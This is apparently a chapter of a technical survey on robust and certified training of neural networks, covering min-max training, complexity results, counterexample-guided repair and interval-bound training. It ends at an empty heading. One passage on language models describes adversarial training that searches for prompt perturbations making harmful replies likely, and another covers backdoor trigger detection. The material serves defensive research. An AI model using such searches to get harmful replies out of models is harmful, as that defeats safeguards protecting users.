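The constraints in this research limit an average over data, such as the average rate of unsafe answers, and do not require every answer to be safe. For example, the model that copies A on 60 per cent of inputs meets the average limit of 0.6, although its violation is 1 on most inputs. Chamon and colleagues' result depends on being able to offset violations on some inputs with good behaviour on others, which a guarantee for every input would not allow.

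Even setting the limit to zero does not guarantee correct behaviour on every input. If violations can't be negative, an average of zero rules out violations on all inputs except a set with zero probability, and an attacker can still choose an input from that set. As with random testing, no finite sample can confirm that the average is exactly zero. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, one version of Chamon and colleagues' bound allows about 1.2 percentage points for sampling error in a violation rate, plus a term that grows with the complexity of the network.

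Giving every input its own constraint and multiplier would require infinitely many of both for a continuous range of inputs, and the sampling bounds weaken as the number of constraints grows. To train for a universal guarantee, a developer therefore has to search for the inputs on which the current θ does worst, which is itself hard.

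## Searching for parameters that survive every input

Training for a universal guarantee combines the search for θ with the search for an input on which θ fails. Written as a single problem, the task is to

> find θ that minimises the maximum of L(θ, x) over all x in X,

where L(θ, x) measures how badly the network violates the specification φ on input x. This is a min-max problem. Marro and Lombardi trace its use in robust training to a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. If L is positive exactly on the counterexamples, then θ satisfies φ everywhere exactly when this maximum is zero or less.

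### A verification problem in every training step

Bollig's faulty maximum network shows why a developer cannot find the worst input once and keep training against it. Suppose the developer adjusts only the output bias and considers only the inputs (100, 0) and (4, 93). The output is 7.9 too high on the first and 0.21 too low on the second. The first error is larger, so the bias should fall. Once it has fallen by 3.9, the output is 4 too high on the first input and 4.11 too low on the second, so the bias should now rise. The worst input changes with θ, and a developer still training against the first input would move the bias in the wrong direction.

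Telling which of two inputs is worse is easy, but finding the worst input in a box X is as hard as verification. Deciding which of two settings of θ is better can require finding the worst input for each. Ordinary training avoids this because it only needs an average, which a random batch of examples estimates well, but such a batch is unlikely to contain the worst input. α,β-CROWN needs two seconds for many of the small ACAS Xu instances, and even at that speed, a million training steps with one verification each would take 23 days.

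### Robustness on a single input

Marro and Lombardi proved how much harder the search can be when it covers parameters as well as inputs. They call a classifier robust on an input x₀ if it gives every input within a distance ε of x₀ the same label as x₀. They assume that inputs have a fixed number of digits, as image files do. For a ReLU classifier with given parameters, deciding whether some input within ε of x₀ gets a different label is NP-complete. Deciding whether there are valid parameters that make the classifier robust on even this one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

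The proof starts from a logical formula with two groups of variables, p and q. Deciding whether some choice of p makes the formula false for every choice of q is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. The proof turns each variable in p into a parameter that must be 0 or 1. It turns each variable in q into an input coordinate between 0 and 1, which counts as true above ½ and false otherwise. Every coordinate of the protected input x₀ is ½, and ε is also ½, so the region around x₀ contains every possible input. The network always gives x₀ the label 0. It gives any other input the label 1 if the formula is true for the corresponding p and q, and 0 if it is false. The classifier is therefore robust at x₀ exactly when its parameters make the formula false for every q.

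The logical part resembles the clause network described earlier, but here the network also has to switch abruptly at ½. This is possible because the inputs have limited precision. If they have two decimal places, then

> 100 · (ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.51))

is 0 for every x up to 0.50 and 1 from 0.51 onwards. No permitted input lies in between, where the function rises.

Suppose the formula has one parameter p and one input q, and is true when they are equal. With p = 1, the input 0.8 counts as true, so it gets the label 1 and the classifier is not robust. With p = 0, the input 0.2 has the same effect. Each of these inputs gets the right label for some value of p, but no value works for both.

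### Which parameters count as valid

If the developer could choose any weights, the answer to Marro and Lombardi's question would always be yes, because a useless constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, would be robust. Their proof rules this out by including in each instance a test of which parameters are valid. In the instances it constructs, only lists of zeros and ones are valid, and the formula determines all other weights. The theorem therefore applies to networks whose parameters the developer can set only in restricted ways.

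The usual accuracy requirement also rules out constant classifiers, but the search must then fit examples, which can be hard on its own. Marro and Lombardi make no assumptions about accuracy, so their theorem does not settle whether robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for an ordinary network with freely adjustable weights and an accuracy requirement.

The theorem as printed also contains a slip. It requires a θ such that *if* θ is valid, *then* the classifier is robust. An invalid θ, such as p = 0.5 in the example, satisfies this automatically, so the answer would be yes for almost every instance. The proof shows that the intended condition is "θ is valid *and* the classifier is robust", because it lists validity among the conditions a solution must meet and later uses the fact that the solution consists of zeros and ones. The proof of a follow-up result repeats the "if", but the main argument is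 sound with "and".

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers repair, which means changing the weights of a trained network so that it meets a specification. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, repair is in Σ₂ᵖ. If they can be any real numbers, Wurm places it in ∃∀ℝ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ for real unknowns, because unknown weights multiply other unknowns, as in exact training. Wurm conjectures that each version is complete for its class.

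Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. For example, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published a defence called defensive distillation in 2016, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it the same year. The pattern fits the theorem but is weak evidence for this explanation, because the theorem compares the hardest instances of two problems, whereas these attacks succeeded because their instances were easy. Marro and Lombardi also list simpler advantages for attackers. An attacker needs only one bad input and can study the finished network, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

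The paper acknowledges that robustness may be achievable with reasonable effort in some cases. It cites a 2019 result by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues on classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold. For these classifiers, a polynomial-time algorithm either proves robustness or finds an input that breaks it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most common practical method, replaces the exact search for the worst input with a quick, imperfect one.

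1. Take a training picture with its correct label, and start from a random picture in the permitted region around it.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move the picture a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If it leaves the region, move it back to the nearest permitted picture. Repeat this several times.
3. Adjust θ with an ordinary gradient step, treating the altered picture as a training example with the original label.

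The loss on the altered picture is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the region, because the search may have missed a picture with a higher loss. Adversarial training therefore reduces a number that can be far below the worst loss. A guarantee would need an upper bound, which a different family of training methods computes.

A search like this can miss the worst input. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its violation is 0.3 · ReLU(−x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5). The violation is 0.3 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. A search that starts below 0 climbs to −1 and returns 0.3. One that starts between 0 and 0.5 cannot improve, because the violation is flat there, and returns 0. Only a start above 0.5 reaches the maximum, and a random start has a one in four chance of landing there. Ten random starts all miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If the network had ten inputs and each had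 to start in the right quarter of its range, about one random start in a million would succeed.

Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Marro and Lombardi trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy ranged from 89.6 to 95.9 per cent on the digits and from 47.9 to 55.8 per cent on the photographs. With adversarial training, these ranges fell to 84.5 to 94.2 per cent and 45.2 to 51.4 per cent.

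### How close heuristic attacks come

Whether the lower bound is good enough depends on how often the quick search misses the worst input. Marro and Lombardi measured something close to this. For about 2,250 test pictures from each collection, they searched for the nearest picture with a different label using seven quick methods, one of which only adds random noise, and kept the closest result. They then used an exact solver to find the true nearest distance.

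On average, the seven methods together overestimated the distance by 2.04 to 4.65 per cent, depending on the collection and the settings. The estimates followed the true distances closely enough for a linear formula to correct most of the error. With lighter settings, the quick methods took about 8 hours on one ordinary computer. The whole study, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 hours of processor time, or roughly five years on a single core.

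These results suggest that finding a nearly worst input is often much easier than one might expect from the NP-completeness theorem. But the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, because the exact solver could not handle larger ones. Even for these networks, it failed to find the exact distance for 12 per cent of the digits and 16 per cent of the photographs. The averages leave out these images, which may well be the ones on which the quick methods do worst.

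An error of 4 per cent can also make a network appear to meet a specification that it violates. If the true distance is 0.098, an overestimate of 4 per cent gives 0.102. A developer who requires the label to stay the same up to 0.1 would accept the network, even though it has a counterexample within that distance. Scaling the estimates down would catch this case, but an average error does not limit how wrong any single estimate can be.

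### Training against a list of counterexamples

A developer who needs a proof can combine training with a complete verifier. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe this loop:

1. Find the θ with the lowest loss that satisfies φ on every input in a list of counterexamples. The list is empty at first.
2. Ask the verifier for an input in X on which the network with this θ violates φ.
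3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and return to step 1.

When the verifier finds no counterexample, the network satisfies φ on all of X. If step 1 always finds the best θ for the current list, the final θ is also the best one that satisfies φ on all of X. The list imposes only some of the conditions in φ, so no θ that meets all of them can have a lower loss than the best θ for the list.

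*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks (2020)* shows the loop working on a small case. Engineers can prove that a system settles at a target state by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases until the system gets there. A small network was trained to be such a function. The verifier found a point where the network failed the conditions for a Lyapunov function, and after retraining fixed that failure, the verifier found another. After the third round of training, the network met the conditions throughout its continuous domain.

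*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates (2024)* trains a controller and its proof function together in the same way. After each failed verification, it adds the counterexample and several nearby points to the training data, so that training corrects the whole neighbourhood instead of memorising one point.

### When the loop ends

The loop does not always end, even for a network with one parameter. Boetius and colleagues give the example f(x) = θ − x, with x between 0 and 1, where the output must never be negative. Step 1 chooses the θ closest to zero, so the loop starts with θ = 0. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the next θ is 1 and the loop ends. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each new θ equals the latest counterexample,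 so θ never reaches 1/2, although the specification requires it to be at least 1.

The following table gives what Boetius and colleagues proved about whether the loop ends.

| Model | Permitted inputs | Counterexample from the verifier | Is the loop certain to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model or single ReLU | A box | The worst one | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst one | Unknown |
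| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst one | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | A box | Any one | No |

For a linear model with a linear specification, the worst violation always occurs at a corner of the box. The list therefore cannot grow forever, because a box has finitely many corners, although a box with 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴. This argument fails for a network with several layers, because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever θ changes. On a real computer, there are finitely many possible inputs, and none can reappear as a counterexample while it is on the list. The loop must therefore end eventually if step 1 always succeeds, but the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of rounds.

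That number can be very large. Suppose the example in which the formula was true when p equals q is extended to 20 parameters and 20 inputs, and the label changes only when every input matches its parameter. Each θ then has exactly one counterexample, the input pattern that matches it, and adding that pattern to the list rules out only that θ. The loop has to go through all 2²⁰ settings, just over a million, before it can report that none is robust.

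A cleverer algorithm could solve this example immediately, but probably not every instance. Wurm shows this for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave on every input that contains them. Detecting a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if its values come from a finite set. If the conjecture about Σ₂ᵖ described earlier is true, no detector can always succeed with a polynomial number of questions to a verifier. The same reasoning applies to Marro and Lombardi's problem because it is complete for the same class, so on some instances even a perfect training procedure and a perfect verifier would have to exchange more than a polynomial number of candidates and counterexamples.

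Results on small networks are more encouraging. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for aircraft control and digit recognition with both kinds of verifier. Repair usually finished sooner with the verifier that returned any counterexample, even though it often needed more rounds, because each round was much quicker. They also tried searching for counterexamples with a gradient attack first and calling the verifier only when the attack found no more. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier, and using it first considerably shortened the repair of the digit network.

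The loop can also fail because step 1 does not find a suitable θ. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 linear models that predict where a database stores its entries. For models this simple, they could solve the whole problem directly with a method that finds a repair whenever one exists. At the stricter of two error limits, 72 per cent of the models met the specification after this method was used, compared with 58 and 30 per cent for two existing versions of the loop. Both versions therefore missed many models that could have been repaired. Step 1 is harder still for a network with several layers, where the loss is non-convex.

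### Repairing one layer

Repair becomes much easier if the developer changes only one layer and lists a finite number of inputs to correct, but it is still NP-hard for an ordinary ReLU network because a changed weight can switch ReLUs on or off. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this difficulty by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which ReLUs are on, and the other computes the output. The repair changes only the second copy, so the on/off pattern for each input stays fixed and the output changes linearly with the weights of the chosen layer.

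For inputs between 0 and 2, their example network computes ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x). It returns −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Let a be the change to the weight inside ReLU(x), b the change to the weight inside ReLU(x − 1), and c the change to the constant −1. At x = 0.5 only ReLU(x) is on, and at x = 1.5 both are, so the requirements are

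> −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8
>
> −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ 0.

These inequalities are linear, and standard software finds that a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0 satisfy them with the smallest total change. The repaired network returns −0.8 and −0.2.

The same change would not work in the original network, because the first ReLU would become ReLU(2.13x − 1), which is already on at x = 0.5 and raises the output to about −0.73, outside the permitted range. Keeping the old on/off pattern prevents this, but it makes the repaired output jump from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, which the output of an ordinary ReLU network never does.

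With finitely many inputs, the method runs in polynomial time and either finds the smallest repair of the chosen layer or proves that none exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. They limited the classifier to nine kinds of object, on which it was 93.6 per cent accurate, and collected 752 difficult photographs, of which it classified 18.6 per cent correctly. They tried ten layers, and in seven of them they found a repair that corrected all 752 photographs. They proved that no repair exists for two layers and ran out of time on the other. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Further gradient training also corrected all 752, but took between 82 and 153 minutes and reduced that accuracy by at least 13 points.

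The guarantee covers only these 752 photographs. To cover infinitely many inputs, the method uses the linear regions described earlier. The repair does not move their boundaries, and the output remains linear within each region, so a linear condition holds throughout a region if it holds at every corner. The list of corners to check is again finite, but its length depends on the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

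For that reason, Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this version only to lines and flat slices of the input space. They repaired an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices in 21 seconds. The repaired network satisfies the safety property everywhere on those slices. They also tested it on 5,466 counterexamples from elsewhere, and the repair corrected all but 290. The property therefore still fails on the full five-dimensional space.

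*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks (2026)* covers a set of similar inputs without listing the regions in that set. The method first computes safe limits on the values that reach the final layer, then solves for the smallest change to that layer that works for every value within those limits. How useful the result is depends on how tight the limits are.

### Adversarial training for language models

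Developers also use adversarial training to make language models refuse harmful requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a min-max problem too. The inner search slightly changes the numbers that represent a prompt, looking for the change that makes a harmful reply most likely compared with a refusal. The outer search then adjusts θ to make the refusal more likely. A model that refused every request would solve this problem perfectly, much as a constant classifier is perfectly robust, so the method also penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

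Hu and colleagues identify two sources of failure. The inner search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, and the training prompts may not include the requests people actually make. They argue that earlier work focused on the inner search, which is why a model may resist an elaborate attack but comply with a reworded request. To cover more requests, they used another language model to generate 1,600 varied training prompts.

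The error from using generated prompts also has a proven limit. If the loss never exceeds M, and ε measures how far the generated prompts for a given reply differ from real ones, then the average robust loss on real prompts differs from the average on generated prompts by at most 2Mε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. But ε is difficult to measure, because nobody has a complete description of the prompts that people write. The limit also applies only to averages, which can hide individual failures.

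Hu and colleagues tested their method on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using 100 harmful behaviours. They report that it made the models considerably more robust to a range of attacks than earlier forms of adversarial training did. This is evidence that better coverage of the training prompts helps, but the attacks are heuristic searches too, so the measured failure rates are only a lower bound on how often the models can fail.

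Language models face a further problem because they write their replies one word at a time. *Adversarial Self-Distillation (2026)* points out that a model looks safe in ordinary tests if it always opens with a refusal, but it may not have learned to correct itself after starting an unsafe reply. The paper therefore trains models on unsafe beginnings that they produce themselves under attack.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and modern systems remain vulnerable. Developers of language models can carry out most of the counterexample loop by finding failures, adding them to the training data and training again. But they have no complete verifier, so when the search finds no more failures, they cannot tell whether any are left.

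## Training with provable bounds

Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst loss, then adjusts θ to lower that bound, whereas adversarial training uses a lower bound. A low enough upper bound for an input proves that no permitted change to that input breaks the specification.

### The interval loss

Most methods use interval bounds, the separate lower and upper limits described earlier. Suppose a classifier with two labels receives a picture whose pixels may each change by up to ε. Interval bounds place the right label's score between 2 and 4 and the wrong label's score between 1 and 3. In the worst case these limits allow, the right label scores 2 and the wrong one 3, so the right label's lead m is −1. The usual training loss for two labels is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its value at this worst-case lead, called the interval loss, is 1.31. If training brings the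 interval loss below log 2, or about 0.69, the worst-case lead is positive and no allowed change to the picture can change the label. With more labels, the formula adds a term for each wrong label, and an interval loss below log 2 still guarantees that the label cannot change.

The limits are simple functions of θ, so gradient descent can lower them like any other loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) estimates that a step of interval training takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. Running a complete verifier at every step would take far more.

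Interval training can also make a network easier to verify without changing what it computes. The network

> f(x) = a · ReLU(x + 1) − a · ReLU(x) + 1 − a

outputs 1 for every x between 0 and 1, whatever the value of a. With a = 1, it is the network from the earlier example of branch-and-bound, for which intervals could prove only that the output is at most 2. In general they give an upper limit of 1 + a, so reducing a to ½ proves a limit of 1.5 without any splitting. Ordinary and adversarial training have no reason to change a, because their losses depend only on the outputs. The interval loss falls as a shrinks.

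Intervals are loose wherever a network subtracts related values, so interval training discourages such subtractions, even though they are often useful. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 allowed per pixel value, the best published network trained only on intervals classifies 67.49 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, according to figures collected by Melis and his co-authors. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture reaches 88.67 per cent.

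### Mixing the bound with an attack

Recent methods therefore combine the two losses:

> (1 − α) · L_adversarial + α · L_interval

The developer chooses α between 0, which gives adversarial training, and 1, which gives interval training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, credits earlier work with finding that being able to move continuously between these extremes is crucial for good results. On the CIFAR-10 task above, a mixed loss of this form, MTL-IBP, raised standard accuracy (the share of unaltered pictures classified correctly) from 67.49 to 78.82 per cent. It also raised certified accuracy (the share classified correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the label) from 55.99 to 64.41 per cent.

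However, a low mixed loss does not prove that the network labels the whole region correctly, because a weighted average of a lower bound and an upper bound need not be a bound of either kind. Suppose an attack on the picture above finds only inputs on which the right label leads by at least 1, so the adversarial loss is 0.31, but misses an input on which the right label trails by 0.1. With α = 0.01, the mixed loss is 0.99 · 0.31 + 0.01 · 1.31, or about 0.32, which is well below 0.69 even though the region contains a counterexample.

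The developer must therefore run a verifier after training. Even a pure interval loss would require this, because a proof for a training picture does not cover a new picture, and any later change to θ invalidates the proof. Training with the mixed loss makes the verifier more likely to succeed on the network, and branch-and-bound makes up for some of the looseness of the intervals.

### Why tighter relaxations trained worse networks

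Researchers had repeatedly found that intervals work better in training than tighter relaxations, even though intervals are among the loosest in use. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same small convolutional network on handwritten digits with each of five relaxations, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and certified each result with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness on a separate network with ordinary training, using a number that sums up how many pictures a relaxation can certify as the permitted change grows. A higher number means tighter bounds.

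| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Bound can jump as θ changes | Highly sensitive to θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |

DeepZ uses the zonotopes described earlier. hBox uses intervals only for undecided ReLUs and tracks the others exactly. CROWN-IBP (R) computes intervals for the hidden layers and uses CROWN's straight lines for the final bounds.

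hBox, one of the tighter relaxations, can certify a network on every picture where intervals can, because each of its bounds is at least as tight. The best network for hBox therefore has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best one for intervals. Gradient descent failed to find that network, so the problem lies in the non-convex search over θ.

### Jumps in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues proposed two reasons for the failure. One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, even though the network's output does not.

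The function f(x) = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w, has a lowest output of 1 for every w between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower line for the ReLU is 0 if at least half of the ReLU's input range is negative, and otherwise it is the input itself, x + w. For w just below 0, CROWN's lower bound on the output is therefore the correct value of 1. For w just above 0, the bound is w, which is almost 0, and it climbs back to 1 as w approaches 1.

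The bound is flat to the left of 0, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't reflect this drop. If another part of the loss pushes w past 0, the bound suddenly falls by 1. Intervals give exactly 1 over the whole range.

hBox jumps for a different reason. If a network computes ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), its output is always 0. While the ReLUs are undecided, hBox treats them as unrelated intervals, and its lower bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs are on for every permitted x, hBox recognises that they cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. In a large network, any undecided ReLU can cause such a jump.

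### Bounds that bend too much

The other reason is sensitivity, the paper's term for how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose a ReLU's input is wx + ½, with x between −1 and 1 and w above ½. The interval method's upper limit for the ReLU is w + ½, which is linear in w. DeepZ and CROWN use a line whose slope is (w + ½)/(2w), which has w in the denominator. The next layer adds up many such ratios with different denominators, and its ReLUs then form new ratios from the sums.

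Jovanović and colleagues measure a bound's sensitivity to the weights by the highest power of δ that can appear in it when all first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient. For intervals and hBox the power is 1, so each bound consists of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN it can reach 60,000 in a network with only two hidden layers of 100 units each. Functions with such high powers can have many local optima in which a search gets stuck, although 60,000 is a worst-case limit and actual bounds may be much smoother.

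They also showed both failures in small experiments. Starting from a randomly initialised network, they adjusted first-layer weights to raise the lower bound on one output. With CROWN, gradient descent crossed a discontinuity where the bound dropped, and it never recovered. With DeepZ, it got stuck at a poor local maximum. Higher values were available in both cases, and gradient descent with the looser intervals reached a better bound.

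### How well the explanation fits

Training with interval bounds gave the highest certified accuracy in five of six combinations of data and network. In the sixth, it reached 40.4 per cent, against 41.1 for CROWN-IBP (R). Repeating some of the experiments with other starting weights, learning rates and optimisers led to the same conclusions.

The two properties explain why each tighter relaxation might do worse than intervals, but they do not predict how the tighter relaxations rank against each other. CROWN-IBP (R) has both defects, yet on a fully connected network for classifying digits it certified 70.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 57.0 per cent for hBox, whose only defect is its jumps.

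A more controlled experiment changed the interval method itself. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a constant ω on each side. Another widened it by an amount that varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, so the bounds were never looser than in the constant version, but they jumped. With ω = 1, the constant version certified 80.0 per cent of digits, averaged over four runs. The sawtooth version reached 81.8 per cent with one tooth per unit, so its greater tightness outweighed the jumps, but 57.0 per cent with 1,000 teeth per unit. This is good evidence that a tighter bound can be worse for training, although the experiment does not isolate the jumps completely, because more teeth also make the bound steeper between jumps.

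Attempts to repair the relaxations did not produce any that outperformed intervals. Removing the jumps usually made a bound looser or more sensitive.

### What later work added

In 2024, Yuhao Mao and colleagues studied propagation tightness, their term for how closely a network's interval bounds match the tightest possible intervals. According to Melis and his co-authors, the study showed that interval training increases propagation tightness, while training without intervals does not. A network trained with intervals adapts to them, as f did when a shrank. Mao and colleagues also found that too much pressure towards tightness worsens the balance between standard and certified accuracy, which is consistent with the success of mixed losses with a small α.

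In 2025, Stefan Balauca and colleagues proposed smoothing the loss by averaging it over small Gaussian changes to θ, so that training can use tight relaxations. In the CROWN example, if the noise on w has a standard deviation of 0.1, about half of the samples at w = 0 fall on each side of the jump, and the average bound there is about 0.54. Averaging turns the jump into a slope, so the gradient reflects it on either side. However, the average has to be estimated from sampled weights, and each sample needs its own bound computation. In 2026, De Palma still described intervals as the method of choice for training, with tighter bounds reserved for the verifier.

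### What relaxations can express

Training could also fail because no network both solves the task and has tight enough bounds. Maximilian Baader and colleagues' 2020 approximation theorem, described earlier, rules out the simplest version of this problem for intervals, but perhaps only if the network can be enormous.

Approximation still leaves some error, and for certain functions no network makes the error zero on every region. The function |x| shows why. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it has an interval bound of 2 when x lies between −1 and 1, twice the true maximum. The more elaborate network

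> 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

computes the same function on this range, and its interval bound is exactly 1, because the outer ReLU cuts off the excess. But if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the bound is 0.2, again twice the true maximum.

Every other ReLU network for |x| also has this problem on some range from −t to t. When t is small enough, each ReLU stays on, stays off or switches exactly at 0, so a cut-off like the one above no longer helps. For the bound to be exact, the output must reach its upper limit at both ends of the range. A weighted sum reaches its interval limit only where each of its terms reaches its own limit, so some hidden unit that contributes to the rise away from 0 must also reach the same limit at both ends. The same argument applies at each earlier layer, back to a first-layer unit whose input, wx + b, would have to reach the same limit at both ends. This is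 impossible because a non-constant linear function rises towards one end and falls towards the other.

Straight-line bounds handle |x| exactly, but they can be loose for functions of several inputs. Bollig's first network computes max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). If a and b lie between 0 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU is (a − b + 1)/2, so the output bound is (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that rewriting the network does not always solve this problem. For some simple convex functions of several inputs, there is no ReLU network on which even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately is always exact.

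A verifier can often compensate for inexact bounds by splitting regions into smaller ones. Nobody has shown how much of the accuracy lost in certified training comes from the limits of such bounds and how much from a search that misses better networks. Jovanović and colleagues point out that results fell far short of what the 2020 theorem allows, which suggests that the search, or the size of the networks, matters a great deal.

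### Certified accuracy in 2026

In June 2026, Melis et al. introduced a mixed method called AD-CERT. It starts with a teacher, a network that has already undergone adversarial training. A student network with the same architecture is then trained to keep its interval loss low and to match, on an attacked picture, the label probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered picture.

The teacher's probabilities replace the plain correct label in the adversarial part of the loss. With plain labels, the loss keeps falling as the right label's lead grows, so no finite lead minimises it. If the teacher gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the only other label 0.1, the student's ideal lead is log 9, or about 2.2. The paper suggests that this smoother target is easier to combine with interval bounds because it doesn't reward ever larger leads.

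The student still needs verification after training. In one of the paper's settings, certification at 2/255, the interval term has a weight of 0.01 and covers changes of only 1/255, so even an interval loss of zero would prove nothing about the full 2/255 region. The evaluation began with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and then used increasingly powerful verifiers, ending with α,β-CROWN, for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. It took about 73 hours, compared with about 7 hours to train the student.

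The table gives their results in per cent. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs with 200 labels.

| Data and permitted change | Teacher, unaltered | Teacher, attacked | Student, unaltered | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
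| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

Training with provable bounds barely reduces accuracy on images of digits. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 (only about 3 per cent of the range between black and white), the network loses almost 20 percentage points of standard accuracy. Even then, the verifier can prove the network's answers for only about a third of the test images.

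The gains over earlier methods for ReLU networks were modest, averaging 0.37 percentage points of certified accuracy on the three photograph tasks. The weight α needs careful tuning. On TinyImageNet, lowering α steadily improved accuracy on unaltered and attacked pictures. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once the interval term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, does better at the largest change, certifying 40.39 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. Its layers prevent any score from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a lead of more than 2ε is enough for a proof. This is the Lipschitz shortcut described earlier, with the constant fixed by the design. But SortNet certifies only 56.94 per cent at 2/255, and 18.18 per cent on TinyImageNet, well below AD-CERT. De Palma takes the result at 8/255 as a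 sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations for changes of this size, which is plausible but unproven.

### Robust, or provably robust

The CIFAR-10 teacher for changes of up to 2/255 withstood strong attacks on 72.41 per cent of the test pictures, more than its student did. When Melis and his co-authors tried to verify the teacher, they could not prove it robust on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds per picture, so they list its certified accuracy as approximately zero.

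With only ten pictures, a result of none is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 26 per cent, if the pictures are typical. De Palma ran a larger check on similar teachers of his own, using the first 500 test pictures and allowing up to 600 seconds for each. At 2/255, the verifier proved six pictures (1.2 per cent), although the teacher withstood attacks on 73.26 per cent of the full test set. At 8/255, the verifier proved none.

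The verifier proved 17.4 per cent of the pictures for his TinyImageNet teacher, whereas the earlier check of AD-CERT's teacher on the same data had proved none of ten. The two teachers are separate networks, so both results may be right. But even if AD-CERT's teacher had the same true rate of 17.4 per cent, a sample of ten would contain no successes about 15 per cent of the time. The estimate of zero for TinyImageNet is therefore not well supported, though the CIFAR-10 gap is.

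A network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 lies between what the verifier proved and what survived the attacks. For De Palma's teacher, that range is about 1 to 73 per cent. The AD-CERT student's advantage is a much narrower range, from 65.08 to 68.39 per cent. A failed proof therefore does not show that the teacher is fragile, and it may well be the more robust of the two. Marro and Lombardi's finding that quick attacks usually come close to the nearest counterexample supports this, though their networks were small.

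The difference arises because provable robustness also depends on the verifier and its time limit. Adversarial training rewards a network for resisting attacks, however many undecided ReLUs and cancelling terms it uses. A developer who only wants fewer successful attacks has reason to prefer the teacher on most of these tasks, but one who has to show that a particular picture is safe cannot use the teacher for that, even if the picture is safe.

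### Doubts about the comparisons

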